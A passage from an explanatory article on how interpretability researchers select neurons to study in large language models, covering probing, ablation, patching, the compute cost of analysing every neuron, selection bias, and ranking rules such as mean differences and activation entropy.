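# Selecting Neurons for Analysis in Large Neural Networks: Cost, Methods and Selection Bias

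## Neurons, rankings and selection bias

Neuron selection is the step in studying a neural network where researchers decide which neurons to examine closely. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behavior through its internal computations. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and many methods for finding out what a neuron does take too many resources to run on every one. Researchers therefore use a procedure called a selection rule to rank, filter or sample the neurons, then study only those selected. Selection bias is the error that arises when the neurons studied differ systematically from those the conclusion is about, or when choosing them distorts the measured result.

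### What a neuron is

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, and a feedforward block, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their results to it.

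A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer of an MLP block, taken after the nonlinearity. It has a list of input weights, *k*, and a list of output weights, *v*, each as long as the residual stream. If *x* is the stream at some token, then, leaving out bias terms and normalisation,

activation of neuron *j*: *a*ⱼ = σ(*k*ⱼ · *x*)

output of the block: *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

The neuron measures how far the stream points in the direction *k* and applies the nonlinearity σ to that number, which typically lets large positive values through and squashes negative ones towards zero. It then adds its own fixed vector *v*, scaled by the result, to the stream. Because σ acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinates are not an arbitrary choice of axes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give this as the reason to expect that single neurons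 may be meaningful on their own.

Grammatical agreement is a convenient example because the right answer is clear: "The key to the cabinet" calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are". In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found an unusually clear case of a neuron that handles this difference in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. An attention head in layer 13 writes a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural into the residual stream, and neuron 2069 of the same layer's MLP reads it. Gemma uses a gated MLP, which multiplies the results of two sets of input weights, so activations can be strongly negative as well as positive. When neuron 2069 is positive, its output favours "are" and "were", and when it is negative, the output vector changes sign and favours "is", "has" and "was". The neuron does the same for the Spanish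 verbs they tested.

Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use it for a single dimension of any component's output, including dimensions of the residual stream and attention head outputs. A better word for the wider class is "unit", meaning any single component that one can analyse, whether a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature (discussed below). A node is one unit at one token position. The distinction between units and nodes affects counts. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, or 131,072 in total, but it has 655,360 neuron nodes on the five tokens of "The key to the cabinet".

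### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. For agreement, they would record activations at the subject noun over hundreds of sentences, train a classifier to label the nouns "singular" or "plural", and test it on new sentences. Gurnee and colleagues limit the classifier to *k* neurons, so setting *k* = 1 picks out a single neuron. Probing does not change the model, and it can show only that the subject's number can be read from a neuron's activations.

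The other two methods change a unit's activation and then run the rest of the model. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its mean over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value that the same unit took on another prompt. For example, one can run the model on "The keys to the cabinet", save a neuron's activation, and insert it into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If this makes "are" more probable relative to "is", the neuron carries some of the information about number. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes this in terms of causal inference, treating the neuron as a mediator between the subject and the verb.

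Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, express the effects of the two interventions as percentages. They measure the agreement gap, the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averages 3.48 for pythia-1b on their test sentences. They single out 18 neurons and one attention head. Mean ablation of this set lowers the gap to 0.76, a drop of 2.72 out of 3.48, so they call the set 78% necessary. Patching in the set's activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moves the gap to −2.29, while changing the sentence itself would move it to −3.48. The patch therefore shifts the gap by 5.77 out of a possible 6.96, which makes the set 83% sufficient.

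### Why researchers study a subset

The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) grants that intuitively one should examine all neurons, but gives two reasons why researchers don't: it takes too much computation, and earlier work claims that only a small subset matters for the model's decisions. Sajjad and colleagues point out that people can't look at plots of every neuron, so they shortlist those with high or low variance, for example, or skip those that never activate. For interventions, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that each unit typically needs its own run of the model, and recommends screening units first with a method that takes less computation. Selection rules like these, which take little computation, are called pre-filters.

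The surveys do not provide a reliable rule for selecting neurons. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that the field has no generally accepted method for deciding which neurons matter, so researchers cannot guarantee that they have picked the right ones, or even put a bound on the probability that they have.

The argument from cost is sound enough. The argument that few neurons matter is an empirical finding, which researchers have often reached by looking at neurons they had already selected. Zhao and colleagues cite two works for it, including Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018). *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* studied translation models of an older, recurrent design and ranked the 500 neurons of the encoder's top layer by how closely each one resembled a neuron in separately trained models. Zeroing the top 50 in an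 English–Spanish model lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. So some neurons in that layer mattered more than others, but the experiment did not test how many neurons a particular behaviour needs across all the layers of a transformer.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) gives mixed support to the idea that a small set of neurons matters. In most settings, zeroing 200 to 400 of the 768 coordinates of a word's representation did not change the output. But the choice of ranking made no clear difference, and the result looks at least as much like redundancy as like a small set of important neurons. Shifting a few dozen coordinates towards the values typical of another grammatical label did have the intended effect on a good share of the words.

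*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides later and better evidence. It scored all the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with a gradient-based estimate, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set every other MLP neuron to its mean. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve agreement almost fully. This test included the neurons outside the selection, and the claim seems to hold for agreement in four simple sentence patterns. It may not hold for behaviours that nobody can write as a template. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches less widely. It starts from the top-ranked neurons for each prompt, scored only at the final token, groups those that occur together, and tests the groups on held-out data within a certain range of layers. Any sparsity it finds is therefore partly sparsity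 among neurons that had already passed the ranking.

### What a study can claim about its neurons

Suppose a study links 20 selected neurons to subject-verb agreement. This could mean that their activations predict whether the subject is singular or plural, that the model uses them to choose the verb form, or that the mechanism of agreement lies entirely in these neurons. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence.

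A probe tested on held-out sentences can show that a neuron predicts a property, but not that the model uses that neuron, since nothing downstream may read the information it holds. Antverg and Belinkov show that prediction and use do differ in practice. Showing use requires an intervention, such as ablation or patching. Showing that the information is found only in the selected neurons also requires testing everything the selection left out. Arora and colleagues do this by ablating the remainder and checking whether the behaviour survives. Yao and colleagues say explicitly that their 18 neurons are not the complete mechanism, because a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal. Their figures support this. Even ablating the whole region from which they drew the circuit, which has some 6,000 times as many MLP neurons, leaves a gap of 0.58, so about a sixth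 of the effect comes from somewhere else.

Different claims about neurons are easy to confuse because they lead to similar names, and a reader can't tell from the name alone which claim is being made. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reviews several well-known cases. "Skill neurons" are so named because their activations predict task labels. The evidence for "safety neurons" comes from an intervention in which acting on roughly 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safe behaviour. The name "knowledge neurons" suggests that a model stores a fact in those neurons, but later work has questioned whether the interventions localise knowledge or act through something more diffuse.

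### Four ways to go wrong

The most obvious error is a false negative, which leaves out a unit that matters. The omitted units need not be weak or obscure. To count the neurons needed for agreement at the subject, Yao and colleagues rank neurons from the highest positive score down, which puts a neuron that strongly favours the wrong verb at the bottom of the list. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) keeps the sign of each effect, positive for neurons that favour the correct verb and negative for those that favour the incorrect one. Neurons can also be missed because of the token position at which they act. Ten of the 18 neurons in pythia-1b act at the subject noun, so a method that scores only the final token would miss them.

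The opposite error is to include units that do not matter. Selection rules usually rely on a proxy, which can mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that a highly active unit may make no difference because a later layer cancels its effect. Yao and colleagues began with 21 candidate neurons, some from a ranking and a few picked by hand, and left three out of the published circuit after finding that removing them changed almost nothing.

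A study can also choose the right neurons but overstate their effects. Any measured effect is part real and part noise, and the largest of many measurements tend to be those that noise has inflated. Measuring more neurons makes this worse. If none of pythia-1b's 131,072 neurons had any effect on agreement, and every measurement were independent, normally distributed noise, the largest would still typically be more than four standard deviations above zero. The remedy is to measure again on data that was not used to choose the neurons. Yao and colleagues, for example, find candidates on 400 sentence pairs and evaluate the circuit on 192 others.

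Finally, researchers may wrongly treat the chosen units as typical of the network. In an example about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked by hand the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions. That is reasonable for drawing a diagram but would be a poor way to estimate how intelligible neurons are. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2's neurons. The explanations fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed to capture the vast majority. Someone who saw only the successes would overestimate how many of GPT-2's neurons can be explained this way. Gurnee and colleagues write that they believe their case studies are representative of neuron families in all large language models. They may be right, but searching for neurons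 that match a feature cannot establish how common such neurons are.

### Neurons and learned features

A standing objection to studying neurons at all is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model that has more features to represent than neurons can spread each feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features. A sparse autoencoder, which tries to undo this, is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is a learned feature that researchers can study in place of a neuron.

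Researchers still use neurons as units of analysis, however. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of learned features and just as faithful to the model, if the activations are taken from inside the MLP block rather than from its output. Neurons also need no extra training, and their activations are quantities the model actually computes. An autoencoder only approximates these activations and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may also split over several of the autoencoder's features, or one feature may absorb part of another's role.

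Studying learned features instead of neurons does not remove the need to choose. Zhang and colleagues say that dictionaries are usually 16 to 128 times as wide as the residual stream. For pythia-1b, whose residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, that would mean between 32,768 and 262,144 learned features in a single layer, compared with 8,192 neurons. Training autoencoders is also expensive, so researchers may train them on only some of a model's layers, which is a selection made before any features are ranked.

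## What it costs to analyse every neuron

Some analyses can be run on every neuron, so it is worth estimating the compute time of a full analysis before selecting any. The estimate requires little more than the number of neurons, the number of model runs per neuron, and the speed of the hardware.

### Counting units

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*.

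Node counts are much larger than neuron counts because each neuron is counted once per token. Llama 3.1 8B has about 9.2 million neuron nodes on a 20-token prompt. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion on a 1,024-token prompt, according to *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

A study can consider every neuron even when there are hundreds of thousands of them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* looked for neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activity predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. The researchers reduced each response to one number per neuron and gave all 348,160 numbers to a probe, with no pre-filter. At 16 bits per number, 2,000 such responses take up 1.4 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory. The probe was trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and it kept between four and nine neurons, depending on the set of questions.

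### A worked example: patching

Activation patching costs far more than probing, because each neuron needs its own forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output. Suppose someone wants to know which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B affect subject-verb agreement. They have 100 pairs of prompts like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and hardware that completes 100 forward passes a second. If they patch each neuron once per pair, at all token positions together, the sum is

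458,752 neurons × 100 pairs = 45.9 million passes

45.9 million passes ÷ 100 per second = 458,752 seconds, or 5.3 days

Five days is tolerable for one question about one small model, but the researcher learns only that a neuron matters somewhere in the sentence. To find out where, they have to patch each token position separately, which for 20 positions takes 918 million passes, or about 106 days.

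The factors multiply, so ten times the hardware would bring 106 days down to about 11, and ten times the prompt pairs would bring it back to 106. At 100 passes a second, Chinchilla's 2.7 billion nodes would take 312 days for a single pair of prompts, and a model of that size would run more slowly. Some computation can be saved without skipping any nodes. A patch in layer 20 cannot change layers 1 to 19, so a program that keeps the earlier results can start from layer 20. That roughly halves the average computation, which would reduce the 5 days to about 2.5 and the 106 days to about 53.

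Ranking the nodes first saves much more computation. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, scores every node with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so 100 pairs take as much as 400 forward passes, or four seconds. Kramár and colleagues then patch the nodes one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, a step they call verification. Verifying the top 1,000 nodes on all 100 pairs takes 100,000 passes, or about 17 minutes.

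The difference between 17 minutes and 106 days comes entirely from not patching the other 9.2 million nodes. Verification catches nodes that were ranked too high, but misses those ranked too low to be checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge a ranking method by the total number of forward passes needed to produce the ranking and then work down it until the *K* nodes with the largest true effects have been verified. A perfect ranking that took no forward passes to produce would need exactly *K*.

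Computing this measure requires knowing the true effects, and so running the exhaustive analysis at least once. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required limited them to a small set of prompt distributions, many of which contain only a single prompt pair. Their evidence that the faster ranking works is good for those prompts, but more limited than the number of nodes might suggest.

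Analysing every unit takes less compute when the units are larger, because the model has fewer of them. Llama 3.1 8B has only 1,024 attention heads, so patching every head on the same 100 pairs takes the same 17 minutes as verifying 1,000 neurons. With large components and short prompts, there is no need to pre-filter to save compute.

### Inputs and connections

A single backward pass from the model's output gives a gradient-based score for every neuron, but finding out what made a neuron active takes a separate backward pass from that neuron.

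*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied both the effects of neurons on the output and the inputs that make them fire, using Llama 3.1 8B. For the effects, it computed every MLP neuron's contribution to the next token at every position in 100 short documents. For the inputs, it measured how much of the preceding text is needed to explain why a neuron fires, using 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer, or 4,096 in all (just under 1% of the total). The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the neurons well only in the first three layers. A random sample suits this question because it concerns neurons in general, not the ones behind a particular behaviour.

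Analysing connections between neurons raises the same difficulty, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. In their study of agreement circuits, Arora and colleagues scored all 458,752 neurons but computed connections only among the top 1,000, a limit they say they set to keep the work tractable. This still left up to 500,000 possible connections per example, compared with about 10¹¹ among all the neurons. A neuron that ranked 1,001st therefore cannot appear in the resulting circuit diagram, however well connected it is.

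ADAG, an automated pipeline for explaining such circuits, selects a subset at a similar point. It estimates every neuron's contribution and keeps the neurons above a threshold, by default 0.5% of the summed scores of the model's five most likely next tokens. It then groups these neurons and has language models describe the groups. The threshold is sensible if a few neurons account for most of the total contribution, but if several thousand neurons each contributed 0.1%, it would exclude all of them before the description step.

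### Storing activations

Llama 3.1 8B produces 458,752 neuron activations per token. At 16 bits each, they take up 0.92 MB, so storing them for a million tokens takes 0.92 TB. Choi and colleagues drew their text from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web pages. The activations for the web sample alone would fill 9.2 PB.

Most neuron studies can avoid storing every activation. A program can process the text once, update a running mean and variance for each neuron, save the 20 passages on which the neuron was most active, and discard the rest. The drawback is that any question not planned for in advance requires another run.

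Sparse autoencoders are harder to train this way, so the published storage figures are large. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk to train a set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and used about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B had taken. Storage rose to about 110 petabytes for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), which covers every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Other researchers can download the resulting autoencoders, so they don't have to repeat the training for these models.

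### Testing pairs and sets

Patching neurons one at a time can miss neurons that work together. If either of two neurons can produce the same effect when the other is disabled, neither will seem to matter when patched alone. Patching neurons in pairs could reveal this, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which form about 10¹¹ pairs. Testing each pair of neurons on one pair of prompts would take 33 years at 100 passes a second.

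Restricting the test to the top 1,000 neurons leaves 499,500 pairs of neurons. Testing them on 100 pairs of prompts would take 5.8 days, slightly longer than patching every neuron in the model individually. The restriction is also a poor fix for the original problem, because neurons that seem unimportant on their own may well fall outside the top 1,000.

Exhaustive search is infeasible for larger sets, because there are about 10¹⁶ sets of three neurons and 10⁵⁰ sets of ten. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) give reason to doubt that any algorithm can find the best set without trying them all. They prove that finding a set of at most *u* neurons that suffices for a behaviour is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer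 scientists believe none exists. Many variants of the problem are hard even to approximate. The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons and the worst case, so a particular trained network could be easier, but a study cannot rely on this.

Searching every possible circuit is impractical even with units coarser than neurons. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats each MLP layer of Gemma 2 2B as a single node and still counts over 79,000 connections. Any subset of them is a candidate circuit, and the number of subsets has more than 23,000 digits. Instead of searching these subsets, Sun scores each connection by the change in the model's performance when that connection alone is ablated. Where the analysis needs a definite circuit, Sun takes the 200 highest-scoring components.

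Arora and colleagues also chose the neurons for their agreement circuits by taking the top of a ranking. This greedy procedure is fast, but it does not show that the set is the smallest possible or rule out that a quite different set would do as well.

### Written descriptions

Describing in words what each neuron responds to was long the obvious example of an analysis that could not cover every neuron. Choi and colleagues had an expert annotator write descriptions for 100 neurons, which took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

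Language models have changed this. In the usual method, one model (the explainer) reads passages on which a neuron was highly active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description. A second model then uses the description to predict where the neuron will be active in other passages, and the accuracy of the predictions becomes the description's score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests a more structured language for such descriptions, gives the cost of writing one as

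cost = *P*ᵢₙ × (*T*ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ + *T*fₑₐₜᵤᵣₑ) + *P*ₒᵤₜ × *T*ₒᵤₜ

The *P*s are the prices of an input and an output token. The *T*s are the numbers of tokens in the instructions, the example passages and the answer. The formula leaves out scoring, which was the main expense in early automated work.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in July 2024 that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing descriptions for a million features cost $3,400. Scoring them by the older method, in which a second model predicts an activation for every token, cost $96,000. Scoring them with EleutherAI's cheaper tests, in which the model only identifies which passages activate the feature or whether the right tokens are marked, cost $2,540.

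Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, published their descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in October 2024. They spent $15,951 on calls to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $5,174 on 2,891 hours of GPU time for scoring, or about 4.6 cents per neuron in total. This is more per unit than EleutherAI's estimate because they described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, generating 25 candidates for each description and keeping the one with the best score. On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the human expert's, with an average correlation of 0.61 against 0.55.

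Later estimates suggest that cost is no longer the main obstacle. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) estimates that writing descriptions costs $200 per million features. At that rate, describing the positive and negative activations of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately would cost less than $200, before any scoring. *Semantic Regexes* estimates $65 for a full set of GPT-2 features with GPT-4o mini, and between $54 and $68 across its own method and two existing ones. Using the larger GPT-4o raises the $65 to $1,088. The choice of explainer model therefore affects the cost far more than the choice among these methods.

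Analysing every unit does not guarantee a useful description of each one. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and a set of autoencoders with 131,000 features each. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never became active, which left nothing to describe, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to what the autoencoders had been trained on, these figures fell to 1% and 15%, so the choice of web text had unintentionally left some features out.

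Neurons in a model like Llama 3.1 8B are less prone to this, because their activations are almost never zero. Choi and colleagues' database covers every neuron, but each description captures only part of what the neuron does, because they show the explainer only the passages with the most extreme activations. They note that a neuron can strongly affect an output at activations well below that range.

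Reading the results also takes time. Llama 3.1 8B has 917,504 descriptions, two per neuron, and a person spending five seconds on each would need almost 1,300 hours. In practice, people search the database for a concept or look up neurons that another method has already ranked highly, as Arora and colleagues did for their circuit about state capitals. Because this selection happens after the descriptions exist, someone else can go back and select differently.

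The following table applies these calculations to Llama 3.1 8B. The times are based on 100 forward passes a second and 100 prompt pairs, unless the table gives another number of pairs.

| Analysis | Approximate cost | Can it cover every neuron? | Where a subset enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 0.92 TB per million tokens if kept | Yes | When choosing what to store |
| Fitting a sparse probe | One number per neuron per example | Yes | The probe itself picks the neurons |
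| Estimating effects with gradients | 4 seconds | Yes | After the ranking, when choosing what to verify |
| Patching each neuron, all positions together | 5.3 days | Yes, for a few behaviours | Before patching, if there are many behaviours or prompts |
| Patching each neuron at each of 20 positions | 106 days | Only with a lot of hardware | Before patching |
| Tracing what activates each neuron | One backward pass per neuron per passage | Rarely | Before tracing, often by random sampling |
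| Computing connections between neurons | About 10¹¹ possible connections | No | After the neurons have been ranked |
| Patching pairs of neurons | 33 years for one prompt pair | No | Before patching |
| Finding the best set of *k* neurons | NP-hard | No | A greedy ranking replaces the search |
| Descriptions by a language model | $200 to $21,000 | Yes | When people decide which to read |
| Descriptions by a person | 27,500 hours | No | Before any description |

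## Choosing neurons by what they encode

Many selection rules rank neurons by how closely their activations track a property of the input. These rules need only recorded activations and labels, such as "singular" or "plural" for each subject noun. A high score shows that a neuron encodes the property, meaning that its activation predicts the property. As with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the neuron.

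Researchers developed several of these rules on the coordinates of a layer's output, which they called neurons, rather than on MLP neurons. The formulas work for both, but some of their assumptions suit one better than the other.

### Differences between class means

The simplest score compares a neuron's average activation on the two groups:

score of neuron *j* = | mean of *a*ⱼ on plural nouns − mean of *a*ⱼ on singular nouns |

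For a property with more than two values, Antverg and Belinkov add up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. The computation requires one round of averaging and a sort.

Scoring neurons by the difference in their mean activation between two groups favours neurons with large activations. Suppose one neuron averages 5.0 on plural nouns and 4.0 on singular nouns, with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. Another averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second neuron separates the groups almost perfectly but scores only 0.4, while the first hardly separates them and scores 1.0. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. In practice, the correction seems to matter little. When Gurnee and colleagues tried both scores on over 100 features, the average results were nearly identical.

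A difference in means also misses a neuron that is moderately active on plural nouns and either silent or very active on singular ones, since the averages may coincide. Information gain can catch such a neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sorts each unit's activations into eight bins, *b*, and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

information gain = H(*Y*) − Σ P(*b*) H(*Y* | *b*)

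Here H is entropy, which is highest when both labels are equally likely and zero when the label is certain. The study compares this ranking with one based on ablation and notes that the two can disagree because information gain does not depend on the model's output.

### Weights of a linear probe

Another approach is to train one linear probe on all the neurons together and rank them by the absolute size of their weights. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, train the probe to minimise

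loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |*w*| + λ₂ Σ *w*²

The λ₁ term (an L1 penalty) pushes most weights to exactly zero, while the λ₂ term (an L2 penalty) tends to spread weight across neurons that carry the same information. After ranking the neurons, the method retrains the probe on the top 1%, then the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the full probe's. For BERT, an early transformer from Google, 400 of 9,984 neurons were enough to predict parts of speech. Predicting a more detailed label for each word's role in the sentence took 1,500.

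Such a set is enough for the probe, but the coordinates outside it may carry much of the same information. When Durrani and colleagues kept the top-ranked 20% of BERT's coordinates and zeroed the rest, the probe labelled 90% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 28% for a random 20%. On the harder task, the ranking made little difference, with 75% correct for the top 20% and 71% for a random 20%.

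Training a linear probe takes seconds or minutes, though searching for good values of λ₁ and λ₂ multiplies that time. Interpreting the weights is a larger problem. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) warn in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that the weights depend on the variance of the activations, on correlations between neurons and on the penalties. If a neuron's activations were all ten times smaller, a probe without penalties would give it ten times the weight. Penalties discourage large weights, so a probe with them might not select the same neuron. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance before training avoids this effect of scale.

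Correlated neurons are harder to rank. An L2 penalty can split the weight between two neurons that carry the same signal, so both rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicate. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of them and drop the other, and which one it keeps can change with the training sample. The four to nine "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B came from an L1-penalised probe, so other neurons may well encode the same thing.

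With many labels, the ranking also depends on how one combines the weights. Durrani and colleagues take neurons for each label in turn. Antverg and Belinkov object that if one label has ten important neurons and another has two, this method would put three unimportant neurons in the first ten places and leave out important ones. They instead average each neuron's absolute weights across the labels.

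### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

A more direct way to judge a neuron is to measure how much it improves a probe's predictions. A greedy search starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the set. An ordinary probe has to be trained separately for every candidate set, so choosing 50 neurons out of 768 takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 training runs.

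Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a probe that they fit only once:

1. For each value *v* of the property, such as "singular", compute the mean vector μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ of the activations.
2. To test a set of neurons *C*, keep only the entries of μᵥ and Σᵥ that belong to *C*. Any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so this gives the probe for *C* without further training.
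3. Compute the probability of each label from Bayes' rule: P(*v* | activations of *C*) is proportional to P(*v*) × P(activations of *C* | *v*).
4. Add the neuron that most raises the log-likelihood of the correct labels, and repeat.

Across 36 languages, an average of 35 of the 768 coordinates in a layer of multilingual BERT captured a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property. Two coordinates largely separated English past tense from present. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prefer to report mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label, because accuracy can mislead. For example, their probe's 65% accuracy on Latin was no better than always guessing the most common label.

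This rule favours neurons that complement those already chosen. A duplicate of the top neuron adds nothing, so it ranks low even if it predicts the property well on its own. The search can miss two neurons that are informative only together. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) lists greedy search and Gaussian activations as the method's two basic assumptions. The Gaussian assumption is doubtful for MLP neurons, whose activations typically cluster near zero after the nonlinearity.

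The size of the covariance matrix is also an obstacle. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it has 14,336² entries, or about 206 million, for each value of the property. It would fit in memory, but estimating it reliably requires far more examples than most studies label. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) solves the training problem differently, by training a single probe whose parameters work for any subset of neurons.

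### Activation-probability entropy

Some properties, such as the language of a text, have many values, and researchers want neurons that respond to one value and not the others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a rule for this. For each neuron and language *k*, they compute *p*ₖ, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They divide each *p*ₖ by the sum over all languages, so that the results *q*ₖ add up to 1, and compute

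entropy = −Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ

A neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.75. A neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages has an entropy of 1.95, the maximum. But a neuron that fires on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others also has an entropy of 0.75, because dividing each rate by the sum of the rates removes differences in overall frequency. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to fire often in at least one language, with a threshold of 51.5% of tokens in Llama 2 70B. They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 out of 2.29 million.

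The method needs a lot of text (they used 100 million tokens per language) but no gradients or training, and it has to store only one count per neuron for each language.

Tang and colleagues tested their selection by setting the chosen neurons to zero and asking GPT-4 to rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the neurons chosen for Chinese lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effect was less specific when two languages were closely related. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but zeroing the Spanish neurons also lowered it to 2.57.

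A neuron can have low entropy without belonging to a single language, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. A neuron that fires equally often in Chinese and Japanese and never in the other five languages has an entropy of 0.69, lower than that of the French neuron above. The rule does exclude neurons that fire in most languages, including any that Chinese depends on.

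Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons, against about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. They suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. The entropy rule may also leave out neurons that English relies on because they fire in other languages too. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. The counts also depend on the chosen thresholds, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the method is highly sensitive to them.

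The rule is still in use. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to both neurons and learned features. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026), Gamboa, Feng and Lee used the rule to look for neurons behind social stereotypes. They replaced the languages with types of text, such as gender-biased, age-biased and unbiased sentences, and kept low-entropy neurons that fired most often on biased text. They compared these with neurons chosen by integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for a stereotyped answer.

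Setting the entropy-selected neurons to zero reduced a standard measure of bias by 20% in Llama 3.1 8B, 5% in Olmo 3 7B and 1% in Gemma 3 4B. Doing the same to the neurons chosen by integrated gradients reduced it more in all three models, by 85%, 26% and 22%. One possible reason for the gap is that the biased sentences came from a crowdsourced collection of stereotypes and the unbiased ones from Wikipedia, so a neuron could get a low entropy by responding to informal sentences about people rather than to bias. The 85% reduction may also partly reflect more random answers, because a model that picks at random between the people in the question has a bias score of zero.

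### Sparse probing and its pre-filter

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* combines several of these rules. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the best probe that uses at most *k* neurons from a layer, and proceeded as follows:

1. Record the activations and label the tokens. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average each neuron's activation over the passage.
2. In each layer, keep the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference between class means.
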